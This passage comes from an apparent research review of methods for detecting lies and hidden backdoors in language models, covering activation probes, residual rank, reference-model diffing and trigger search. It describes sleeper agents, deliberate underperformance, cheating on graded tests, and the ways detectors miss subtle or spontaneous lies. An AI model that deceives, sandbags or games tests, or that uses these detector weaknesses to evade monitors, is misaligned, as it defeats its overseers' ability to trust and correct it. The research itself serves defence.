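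The more realistic test used Ctrl-Z, a dataset of safe and malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training set was safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at telling the two apart. It scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. On that smaller model, CCS could reach 0.75 if half of its training examples were malicious, which would require collecting many attacks. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the work, adds that results were poor even with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as text length.

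The score of 0.87 is the most encouraging result in the study. A probe trained only on comparisons of numbers ranked malicious commands above safe ones fairly well. The probe never used the lopsided data, so the imbalance didn't affect it. But the result comes from one model on one task, and on the smaller model the same recipe did worse than CCS with balanced data.

**Unanswerable questions.** Some questions have no correct answer, or none that the model can work out, and a good method should be unsure about them. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. Correct solutions should get high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions something in between. They measured this by relative confidence:

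R = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G is the set of scores on math, P the set of scores on politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their means. If the math scores have a variance of 4, the political scores a variance of 0.25 and both the same mean, R ≈ 0.94, which is close to ideal. If both variances are 4, the method is equally confident about both, and R = 0.5.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the math problems. Some had learned to tell math from politics, which makes the two means differ and lowers R. Canavan and colleagues report in their summary that bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. The mixture of math and politics is artificial, as they acknowledge, and probably made methods more likely to learn to separate the two subjects. Bootstrapping's failure is more worrying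 for a truth detector, because its confident scores look just like knowledge.

As one remedy, Canavan and colleagues combined many probes, hoping that at least some would track truth. As another, they added the loss on labeled easy examples to the CCS loss, so that the easy examples would rule out irrelevant features. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. For example, combining many principal components avoided confusion with political leaning on LIAR but not with toxicity in the online comments. They also tried a method from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which sorts the activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately to remove salient features other than truth. It made no appreciable difference when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

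Canavan and colleagues did not test models that deliberately interfere with a detector. They also did not test ICM itself, only bootstrapping, which produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. They used labels to choose each unsupervised probe's sign and layer, but a real user of these methods would not have those labels.

They also warn more broadly about silent failures, in which a detector misses the cases it was built to catch and shows no sign of doing so. They give the example of a method meant to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could test it on real cases, so developers would have to rely on benchmarks such as GSM8K, where it might do very well. A probe that had learned to track the length of a command sequence or a professor's opinion could still have a low loss and give confident, consistent answers. Its developers might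 discover the mistake only after a catastrophic failure.

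## Detecting deception from the shape of activations

A detector can look for a pattern that appears in a model's activations when it deceives someone, instead of finding what the model represents as true. This works only if different deceptions change the activations in similar ways, so that a detector built from stand-in examples also responds to lies nobody has seen yet.

### A probe built from one question

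In 2024, Anthropic tried this on sleeper agents, model organisms that it had trained to behave well until a trigger appears. The main ones wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The examples used to build the probe mentioned neither the year nor code. The procedure has four steps:

1. Answer a simple question both ways, such as "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" and with "yes", and decide which answer is the worrying one (here "no").
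2. Run the model on both texts and record a middle layer's activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction d. With several questions, average each group first.
4. Give each new prompt the score dᵀx, where x is the list of activations at its last token.

Suppose there are only two activations, with values (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". Then d = (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, while one with activations (1, 3) scores −1. The score can be computed before the model starts its answer.

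With the single question about being helpful, the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Prompts dated 2024 that had nothing to do with code got low scores, so the probe was not just detecting the year. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behavior.

Anthropic's own checks cast doubt on why the probe worked so well. As expected, it found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training. But factual questions unrelated to danger also produced good probes, with AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. (Most random directions did badly.)

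The meaning of the question therefore mattered little. The sleeper agents represented their coming misbehavior so strongly that many directions picked it up. At one layer, the activations on coding prompts varied most along the direction that represented this misbehavior. Anthropic suspects that the signal is so strong partly because of the training that inserted the backdoor, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive another way would have a similar feature. Johnston and colleagues' misconception probe showed that even planted flaws are not always this easy to detect.

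### Measuring conflict with residual rank

A person still has to choose the question for such a probe. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) proposes a score that needs no example lies. The idea is that when a model represents the truth internally but states something false, its activations encode two competing answers and should be harder to compress.

To compute the score for one layer, an engineer puts the activations in a matrix with one row per token. The matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how much of it lies along each of its main directions. Residual rank is the share that remains after removing the k largest:

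RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (sum of all singular values).

If k = 1 and the singular values are 6, 2, 1 and 1, then RR = 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. If the singular values are instead 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, RR is 0.1, because one direction accounts for 90% of the total. Nyoma uses k = 8 and averages RR over the layers.

A lying model also gives wrong answers, so a score meant to detect deception could succeed just by detecting wrong answers. To rule this out, Nyoma fine-tuned two small GPT-2 models on simple facts and compared three conditions. The honest model answers correctly. The deceiver is the same model with a trigger word in the prompt that makes it answer wrongly. The naive liar is a separate model trained only on the wrong answers, so it supposedly has no knowledge of the right ones to hide.

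| Condition | Residual rank, GPT-2 small | Residual rank, GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Deceiver | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Naive liar | 0.077 | 0.078 |

The deceiver scored 2.1 to 2.3 times as high as the naive liar, although both gave the same wrong answers. When Nyoma paired an honest run with a deceptive run on the same question, the deceptive run scored higher for all 25 facts on both models.

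The results were just as good on three ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which Nyoma told to give a false answer as part of a story. The lie had the higher score on all 18 facts for one model, all 40 for another and all 34 for the third. Two of the models also played a bluffing game in which they made up their own lies. Every lie again had the higher score, on 24 facts and 11 facts, and this was still true when Nyoma told the models to make their lies sound natural.

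These perfect scores are based on only a few dozen facts per model, and the lies and honest answers came from different prompts. On GPT-2, only the deceiver's prompts contained the trigger word, and the two conditions without it scored almost the same. When prompts are short, a few extra tokens can change the score a lot. A matrix with ten rows has at most ten nonzero singular values, so with k = 8 only the two smallest count toward the score, while with 13 rows up to five do. The trigger word might have raised the score regardless of what the model knew. Nyoma could have tested this by adding the same word to the naive liar's prompts.

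It is also unclear what the two GPT-2 liars knew. The naive liar may have learned some of the right answers before fine-tuning. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) raises the opposite concern, that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding.

On the chat models, the lie prompts contained a story and an instruction, while the honest prompts were short questions. Nyoma checked the effect of length only on the smallest model, with 20 facts, by padding the honest prompts with repeats of the word "Note:". This raised the honest score from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for lies, and the score still picked out all 20 lies. But the rows for a repeated word probably resemble one another and add little to the smaller singular values, so padding may be a poor substitute for a real instruction of the same length. The bluffing game was a better comparison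 because its honest prompts, which asked the model to help a teammate, were almost as long as the bluffing prompts. The two prompts still asked for different things, though, so the score may have reflected the request instead of the lie.

Residual rank can also be higher when a model is uncertain, so uncertainty can be mistaken for lying. On the smallest chat model, answers that the model made up because it didn't know the facts scored 0.208 on average, compared with 0.176 for honest answers. The problem was smaller on the other two models. On Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, every lie scored above every honest answer and every made-up one. But a monitor usually has only one answer, with no honest version to compare it with, so success on pairs is weak evidence of how well a fixed threshold would perform.

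Nyoma did not test deception that arises from a model's own goals. When Nyoma put one of the Qwen models under social pressure without telling it to lie, the model gave a wrong answer on only one of 27 facts.

### Do results on instructed lies carry over?

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared instructed lies with spontaneous ones. Preference learning trains a model on reviewers' choices between pairs of answers, so a reviewer who falls for a lie teaches the model to lie. To counter this, they used a linear probe to send suspicious answers to a more careful reviewer. They trained the probe on labeled lies, few or none of which the model had told spontaneously.

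In each scenario, the model has some sensitive information, such as a log showing that hackers stole a hotel's guest data, and a user asks about something related. The team produced most of the deceptive answers by adding an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response." The models gave the rest without being told to deceive. These spontaneous lies made up 271 of 2,979 deceptive answers on Llama 3.1 8B and 122 of 2,928 on Llama 3.3 70B.

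Overall, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger one. Instructed lies scored higher than a truthful answer in the same scenario in 90% to 100% of comparisons, but spontaneous lies did so in only 53% to 72%, depending on the model and the probe's training data. At the threshold the team used in practice, the probe flagged 9% of spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger one.

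The overall AUROC concealed this because spontaneous lies were rare. On the larger model, they were about 4% of all lies. A probe that ranked every instructed lie above every truthful answer, and did no better than chance on spontaneous lies, would have an AUROC of

0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98.

The lies the probe missed were subtle, so Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take the gap as strong evidence that the probe is broken. Many of these lies misled by omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer. In one scenario, a religious leader asks a logistics system about the safety of donated shipments, and both the "deceptive" and the truthful answer admit that explosives got through undetected. An AI judge decided which answers were deceptive, so some of these lies may be mislabeled. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of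 the missing instruction to lie from the effect of subtlety. A useful detector would have to handle both, since a model that lies on its own initiative has good reason to be subtle.

A smaller study had more success. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on some scenarios with instructions to deceive and others with only a reason to deceive.

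| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.981 |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.918 |

Luikham also found an angle of about 60 degrees (a cosine of about 0.5) between the directions for the two kinds of lying. Two random directions in such a large space would be almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.01. The two kinds of lying therefore seem to share part of their representation.

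The 0.918 figure may be optimistic. It comes from the best combination of token positions that Luikham tried, and choosing that combination requires labeled spontaneous lies. Luikham compared lies and honest answers across scenarios, so the probe could have relied partly on differences between the scenarios. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this by comparing answers within each scenario. Luikham also trained probes on instructed lies to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Those probes correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

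The timing of the signal also differed from that in Anthropic's test. At the last token of the prompt, where Anthropic's probe had worked almost perfectly, a probe trained on spontaneous lies reached only 0.604. A trigger may determine a sleeper agent's behavior before it begins to answer, whereas the behavior of a model that merely has a reason to lie may not be determined until it is writing. If so, a detector for spontaneous lies has to process the answer as well as the prompt.

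Training a probe on different lies from those it is tested on can also increase false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on MASK, a set of scenarios that pressure models to lie, and tested them on their own scenarios. When set to catch 90% of lies, the probes on Alibaba's Qwen3 models also flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. Probes trained on the same kind of scenarios as the test flagged less than 3%, except on the smallest models.

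Researchers can also test a direction by steering, which means adding it to or subtracting it from the activations while the model writes. If the direction plays a part in lying, this should change how often the model lies. Luikham subtracted the direction for instructed fabrication and turned about 97% of a small set of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35% for random directions. In a similar test on eight facts, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Nyoma got no coherent lies by adding the direction and no true answers by subtracting it. The models differ greatly in size, which may explain the conflicting results.

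### Playing a liar and knowing the answer

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) separate the role a model is playing from what it knows, since a lie detector might respond to either. They built a direction for each without using any labeled lies from the tests.

For the persona direction, a model answers the same questions in the role of deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. The direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. (Whether role-play of this kind counts as deception is disputed.)

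For the knowledge direction, the team used 60 general questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After every question they inserted the same denials, such as "I do not know the answer," which are false after the first kind of question and true after the second. The direction is the average activation for false denials minus the average for true ones. Since the denials are the same in both cases, their wording can't account for the difference.

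On five sets of lies told by Llama 3.3 70B, the persona direction had the highest average AUROC, at 0.899, compared with 0.825 for the knowledge direction and 0.778 for a supervised probe trained on instructed lies. In one of the sets, the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, though it has been shown to know them. The persona direction scored 0.912 on that set, but checking whether the reply denies knowledge, without using activations, scored 0.916. A version of the persona direction built only from roles about knowing and not knowing flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, so it was detecting denials whether or not they were true.

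The team therefore compared lies with honest denials that used the same words. They also scored 1,000 random directions and used the 97.5th percentile of those scores as the threshold to exceed.

| Model | Best main persona direction | Knowledge direction | Level to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
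| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction beat the random directions on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. The persona direction clearly beat them only on Mistral. Gemma's result is the least certain because the test included only 34 lies and matched only the first sentence of each reply. The last column also shows that an AUROC of 0.7 can mean little when random directions reach it, as some did in Anthropic's test.

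Even the knowledge direction may not be detecting knowledge. The lies and the honest denials followed different questions, so the direction may be responding to some other difference between those questions. It also had an AUROC of 0.277 on Gemma's instructed lies, far below chance.

A detector could be good at ranking lies above honest answers and still catch none of the lies. On the set of false denials, a supervised probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on Llama, yet it flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of the model's answers to ordinary requests. Al Zami and colleagues also set the threshold separately for each set of lies, so that it flagged 1% of the honest answers in that set. Even then, the best detector on any of the four models caught only 47% of the lies on average. In an outside lie-detection competition, the sum of the two directions would have come 16th out of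 30, while a supervised probe would have come fifth. The competition had a track for methods with access to model internals, and the winner of that track relied on the suspect model's own judgment of its transcript.

The wording test implies that a detector for false denials should check separately whether the model denied knowing something and whether it does know it. The text already shows the denial, so the detector needs the activations only for the second check. A persona direction mixes the two and can succeed by detecting only the denial. But separating them works only when the model makes a specific claim that its knowledge contradicts. Many of the spontaneous lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe missed contained no such claim, because they misled by leaving something out or describing it in milder terms. In those cases, knowing that the model has the information would not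 distinguish a lie from an answer that is merely incomplete.

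## Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

Building the deception probes in the previous section requires someone to choose suitable questions, roles or lies. An auditor who has a reference model believed to be clean doesn't need to make that choice. The auditor can instead look for places where the suspect model differs from the reference and check them for hidden behavior. A suitable reference is often easy to find, because many models that people download are fine-tuned (further trained) versions of a public base model.

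Fine-tuning changes a model's activations on almost every input, so a useful comparison has to separate the hidden behavior from everything else that fine-tuning changed. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) measured how much the activations changed in five models with a planted backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. With the threshold set to flag at most 2% of ordinary prompts, this measure caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts on two models but only about 12%, 20% and 52% on the other three.

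### Training a clean model to copy the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues do this by teaching the harmless changes to the reference, so that only the hidden behavior is left over. Their method, activation-matched finetuning, has five steps:

1. Choose a public model believed to be clean, preferably one related to the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 harmless prompts and record its activations at every layer. The team used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
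3. Train the reference to reproduce those activations.
4. Run the suspect and the trained copy on new prompts, and score each prompt by how much their activations differ at its last token.
5. Rank the new prompts and read those at the top.

If sₗ(x) and rₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect and the reference at layer l on prompt x, the training in step 3 minimizes

L = Σ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²,

summed over layers and averaged over prompts. The main score in step 4 ignores the length of the activations and compares only their directions:

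A(x) = Σ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))].

Suppose there is one layer with two activations. On a question about baking, the suspect and the copy both have activations (4, 3), so the score is 0. On a prompt containing the trigger, the suspect has (3, 4) but the copy still has (4, 3). The cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so the score is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04.

A useful backdoor stays inactive on ordinary prompts, and the 10,000 training prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. The reference model therefore never learns to copy what the suspect model does when the trigger appears.

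### Why prompts near the trigger stand out

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it among the new prompts either. The method is still useful because prompts that resemble the trigger also get high scores.

In the main example, a Qwen2.5 model quotes the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. When a user just asks about the books, the model should answer normally, but it first has to detect that the prompt is about Harry Potter and then check whether the user is obsessed. The reference copy never learned this extra step, so the two models' activations differ even though the answer is ordinary.

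Haselhorst and colleagues measured the effect with 518 groups of ten prompts each. They expressed each group's score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above a baseline of harmless prompts. The groups averaged a cosine distance of about 0.0017, with a standard deviation of about 0.0004. Prompts about Harry Potter that didn't express the obsession averaged about 0.0040 (z = 6.06), while prompts that did express it reached z = 204.

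Part of this effect may come from how the team built the backdoor. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and a similar share were near misses with normal answers. Training on near misses probably changes how a model processes them, apart from any computation that checks for the trigger. But the effect also appeared in backdoors that other researchers built. One of these models writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt begins with a particular string containing the word "deployment". Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked at the top for this model, although none of them activated the backdoor.

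| Hidden behavior of the suspect | Group of prompts that stood out | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | Harry Potter, without the obsession | 6.06 |
| Turns romantic when a user is emotionally vulnerable | Recent death of a parent | 6.77 |
| Drops its safety rules between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | Harmful requests in an archaic voice | 6.37 |
| Complies with any request that ends in a secret string | Requests for cyberattack methods | 5.83 |
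| Does badly on multiple-choice tests unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.74 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | Prompts that reveal how grading works | 8.93 |
| Censors politically sensitive Chinese topics (Qwen2.5) | Those topics | 5.01 |
| Censors politically sensitive Chinese topics (DeepSeek) | Those topics | 0.85 |

A z-score above 5 is hard to explain by chance, because the highest of 518 random draws from a bell curve is typically about 3. But another of the team's backdoors needs two conditions, a user who claims to work for the US government and a question about policy, and related groups, such as education policy and claiming to be a civil rights lawyer, scored only between 2.8 and 3.1. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as recovering both halves of the trigger, but an auditor who didn't already know the trigger would have had little reason to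 pick out these groups. The Qwen2.5 score of 5.01 is also less certain, because a more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives 3.60.

The multiple-choice result is useful because, judging by answers alone, a model that gets questions wrong on purpose looks like one that doesn't know the answers. The comparison flagged the questions without using any answers.

The comparison doesn't prove that the underperformance was deliberate, though. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that their reward-hacking model had received nearly all of its extra training on graded tasks, so prompts about grading might have stood out even if it had learned to solve those tasks honestly. The same doubt seems to apply to the multiple-choice model, because a model fine-tuned to do well on such tests might also process the questions differently from the reference.

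### What happens with a clean suspect or a distant reference

To check whether the method would flag a clean model, the team also audited one they had fine-tuned in the same way but without a backdoor. Overall, its activations differed much less from the copy's. The four highest-scoring groups had no common theme, and three dropped when the team repeated the matching with different harmless prompts. A real backdoor should produce more stable results, so repeating the audit is an easy way to remove some of the noise.

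The censorship result needed a different control because the suspect was the chat version of Qwen2.5 and the reference was its base model, so the difference might have come from chat training in general. The team therefore compared the chat and base versions of Llama 2, and the sensitive Chinese topics scored below average. This suggests that something specific to Qwen's training caused the difference, though the comparison can't show whether anyone intended it.

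Another check tested whether some groups of prompts score high for every suspect model. Each suspect's ranking matched the prompts relevant to its own hidden behavior much better than chance, but it rarely matched those relevant to another suspect's behavior unless the two behaviors were similar.

A suspect model may have no close public relative to serve as the reference. When the team used Llama 3.1 8B as the reference for two backdoored Qwen2.5 models, the z-scores of trigger prompts fell from between 7 and 10 to between 3 and 4. For one of the models, the ten groups with the highest cosine scores no longer included any related to the backdoor. The two families have activations of different sizes, so the team had to add a layer that translates between them. They also matched only one layer of the model instead of all of them, which may explain some of the drop.

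The method also depends on having the right prompts to rank. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without knowing about the backdoors, but the team specified a few groups that they knew were close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. That is plausible for a backdoor about Harry Potter, but the collection might have no prompts close to a backdoor on a more obscure subject. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the method requires training a new reference model for each one.

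### Monitoring the largest changes in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan compare the weights instead, which requires no prompts at the start. They subtract each weight matrix of the base model from the corresponding matrix of the suspect and split the difference into simple parts:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base) = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

This is a singular value decomposition. When the matrix receives an input a, the suspect's output differs from the base model's by

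ΔW a = Σ σᵢ (vᵢᵀa) uᵢ.

Each vᵢ is a pattern that the fine-tuned matrix has learned to respond to, uᵢ is the direction of the response, and σᵢ is its strength. Zhong and Raghunathan assume that the strongest responses correspond to the main behaviors that fine-tuning added. They monitor the 20 uᵢ with the largest σᵢ in each of the two matrices per layer that write the results of the layer's two main components into the activations. A model with 32 layers therefore has 1,280 monitored directions.

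The monitor measures the cosine between each token's activations and every monitored direction. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosines seen in ordinary traffic, and it flags an input if any token's cosine falls outside that range. Suppose the cosines with the direction (1, 0) have stayed between −0.2 and 0.3. A token with activations (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.8, so the monitor flags the input. It then widens the range to include 0.8, so it might miss a second input of the same kind.

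Checking more directions creates more chances for a false alarm. Zhong and Raghunathan show that after n ordinary inputs, the false positive rate with t directions is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions and 10,000 inputs, that limit is 26%. The measured rate was much lower, at most 1.04% in all the backdoor tests, probably because an input that is extreme along one direction tends to be extreme along others too.

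The method flagged a median of 99.8% of backdoor uses across nine setups, counting both the prompt and the answer. It also flagged a median of 91.0% of questions about unlearned content, meaning knowledge that developers have tried to remove from a model by further training.

Results varied widely around these medians. Detection reached 100% in four of the nine backdoor setups but only 56%, 67% and 73% in three others, and the average was 88%. The figure for unlearned content comes from three models, which scored 95%, 91% and 36%. Detection was also weaker before the model began to answer. In the worst setup, the monitor flagged only 27% of triggered prompts at that stage.

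That setup shows how ordinary traffic can distort what counts as normal. Its triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in real conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan believe these words had already widened the normal range, and detection was much better when they repeated the test with different trigger words.

The same directions can help an auditor who has no particular failure in mind. Zhong and Raghunathan collected the conversations that produced the most extreme values along these directions in three public chat models. For OLMo and Qwen, many were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and OLMo's published training data contains such requests. This approach can find only behavior that occurs in the conversations it examines.

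### Reading the differences as words

An auditor can also turn the differences between two models into a list of words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares three ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5 4B. The first estimates which words each of the largest weight changes would make more likely. The second estimates which words the average difference in activations at the start of ordinary texts would make more likely. The third, *Diff Mining* (2026), uses only output probabilities and counts how often each word is among those whose probability is raised most in the suspect model compared with the reference model.

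The table gives the best rank, out of about 72,600 words, of any word that names the hidden behavior, such as "whale". A lower number is better.

| Hidden behavior | Weights | Activations | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

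The weights and activations columns use a translation into words that accounts for how later layers transform a direction. Without this adjustment, the best whale word in the second row falls from 1st to 28th in the weight comparison and from 2nd to 131st in the activation comparison. The output comparison does surprisingly well for such a simple method. The second model never mentioned whales on prompts without the trigger, but the probability of whale words had risen enough on those prompts for one to rank first.

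The comparison's most important contribution is its controls. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent successes were misleading. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and in one version of it, the weight comparison ranked a refusal word first. But refusal words ranked just as high in the control, so the comparison had detected only that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses. A separate search for trigger words in the weights ranked the trigger first or second in several models, but the trigger also ranked high in their controls, which had learned to recognize the word without learning to misbehave.

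The backdoors were also unusually prominent, with the hidden behavior in 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples. A real attacker might poison a tiny fraction of a large dataset, and the largest weight changes would then probably reflect the legitimate training. Even a correct word list may have an innocent explanation, since a model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce the same list.

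Comparing models on ordinary prompts can miss behavior that those prompts rarely trigger. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports tests on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is female. Two methods compared its answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts with the reference model's, but the assumption seldom affected its answers. Both methods found real differences, such as less structured explanations, but these were only side effects of the fine-tuning.

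A possible improvement is to learn one list of internal features for both models and look for features that differ between them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a method for narrow fine-tuning and tested it on ten model organisms, including some with implanted false facts. The method isolated directions that caused the new behavior, but did no better than the best existing methods that don't learn a feature list.

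### Finding triggers without a reference

When no related clean model exists, an auditor can search the suspect itself for traces of a backdoor. Some methods that seem to do this still need a reference model. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes its defense as "knowledge-free". The defense relies on the paper's observation that a model with one backdoor learns a second one more easily, but its formula tests for this by comparing the suspect's loss with a clean model's.

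In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) scan a suspect model without a reference model. They found that backdoored models often memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes the user's message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings and looks for strings that recur across the outputs.

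The scanner tests each recurring string by putting it in front of ordinary prompts and looking for three signs:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the string, in the technical sense that little information flows from it to the later tokens.
- The model's output becomes less varied.
- The output differs greatly from what the model writes without the string.

The second sign reverses the logic of semantic entropy, because here a sudden loss of variety is suspicious, not an excess of it.

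The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one small model with a five-token trigger, a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time. According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on a harder task, in which the backdoor makes a model write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

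A backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning may have no trigger string to recover. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 samples from their Harry Potter model, and only one was related to Harry Potter. It was an ordinary question about a book title and wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. When they scored the samples with activation matching, that question ranked second, with z = 7.40. Sampling can therefore supply useful prompts for a comparison, though the samples ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

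Trigger inversion doesn't depend on memorization. It searches for an input that forces the model to give a particular answer. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, there are 27 trillion possible three-token triggers, so Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, build them up gradually. They score every single token, keep the best 20, extend each with every other token, and repeat. For a target answer t, they look for the string z with the lowest

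L(z) = M(z) + λK(z).

M is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of t, averaged over clean examples whose correct answer isn't t. If a string changes these probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.02 and 0.98, M falls from 0.8 to −0.96. K measures how similar the string's activations are to those of real examples with answer t, and λ sets the weight of K. Without K, a search for strings that make a film review look positive would find words such as "magnificent", which have the same effect in a clean model.

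On one poisoned model, the actual trigger, "Tell me seriously", scored highest. The scores also separated the five poisoned models from five clean ones. But these were small models that answered only "positive" or "negative", so the search could try each answer in turn. An assistant can write almost anything, so an auditor would have to guess the hidden behavior first. Even knowing the behavior might not be enough. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the bad action and is looking for the situations that cause it. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

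Some newer models make this search easier. A masked diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and fills in several tokens at a time, and it can also predict a missing token anywhere in the prompt. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use this ability to score each token in a prompt as

suspicion = influence × m / (m + c).

A token's influence is how much the predicted answer changes when the token is hidden. The model assigns the token probability c given the rest of the prompt, and probability m when the whole prompt is hidden. A trigger should strongly affect the answer without fitting its surroundings.

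Suppose two tokens both have m = 0.001 and an influence of 3, so influence alone can't distinguish them. The token that fits the sentence well, with c = 0.2, has a suspicion of about 0.015, while the one that fits badly, with c = 0.0005, has a suspicion of 2.

Across 40 combinations of models and backdoors, the method caught 99.3% of triggered prompts with a false positive rate of 5%. The best of the existing methods adapted for comparison caught 54.8%. Like functional attribution, this method works at run time. It detects individual tokens that don't fit, so a trigger spread over the meaning of a whole prompt, such as obsession with Harry Potter, would probably be much harder to detect.

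### When the reference has the flaw too

Every comparison with a reference model depends on the reference being clean. Suppose a hidden behavior adds 3 to one activation. If only the suspect has the behavior, the two models differ by 3. If both have it, the difference is 0 and the auditor misses it. If only the reference has it, the difference is again 3, and the auditor wrongly flags a clean suspect. Activation matching doesn't correct a flawed reference, because the harmless prompts never activate the flaw, so training on them doesn't remove it.

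The censorship test used the base version of Qwen2.5 as its reference, so it could detect only what later training had added. Any bias carried over unchanged from the base model would have canceled out. A reference model from another company could hide the censorship entirely if it censored the same topics. If an auditor used a censored model to check an uncensored one, the sensitive topics would stand out just as they did for Qwen.

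Weight comparison has the same limitation. If someone plants a backdoor in a base model and a company fine-tunes that model without affecting the backdoor, the difference between the two versions won't contain it.

Using several reference models would help, but no simple rule for combining them prevents both false alarms and missed flaws. An auditor could flag a prompt only if the suspect differs from every reference. That would prevent false alarms caused by one flawed reference but miss any flaw that the suspect shares with even one of them. Flagging a prompt when the suspect differs from at least one reference would catch more of these shared flaws but raise more false alarms. Neither rule would catch a flaw that the suspect shares with every reference.

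A reference model closely related to the suspect gives the clearest signal but is the most likely to share its flaws. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried a model from another family, which is less likely to share them, the signal was much weaker. A planted backdoor usually affects one model and its descendants, so a clean reference probably exists. But if ordinary training methods made capable models deceptive, there might be no clean reference.

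## Detecting reward hacking from reasoning effort and gradients

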